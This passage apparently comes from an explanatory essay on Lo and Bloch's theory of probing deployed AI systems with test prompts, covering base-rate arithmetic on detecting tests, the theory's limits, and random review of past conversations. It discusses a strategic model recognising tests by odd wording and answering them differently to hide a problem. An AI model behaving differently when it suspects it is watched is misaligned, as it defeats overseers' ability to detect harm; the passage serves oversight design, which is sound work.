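But such a model only has to guess whether the current prompt is a test, not whether anyone is probing in general, and rare probing helps the operator by making that guess harder. If 40% of tests and 10% of ordinary requests have odd wording, and one prompt in 1,000 is a test, then a prompt with odd wording has only a 0.4% chance of being a test. A model that hid its problem whenever it saw odd wording would also hide it in 10% of ordinary requests.

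In Lo and Bloch's theory, a probe is just as informative even if the adversary recognises it. But a strategic model that recognised a test could answer it differently, which would lower s or D. The theory also assumes that both sides know exactly how a change would affect the probes, which is false for an unknown kind of harm. Finally, it assumes that the change comes at a random time with a known probability, but an attacker could choose the time.

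If the harm is visible in real conversations, a case Lo and Bloch's model excludes, experts can review a random sample of past conversations instead of sending test prompts. The AI system has already given those answers, so it can't change them or detect the review. The operator can therefore review as many conversations as the budget allows. Test prompts are still necessary for behaviour that has not yet appeared in real use, such as a response to a rare trigger.
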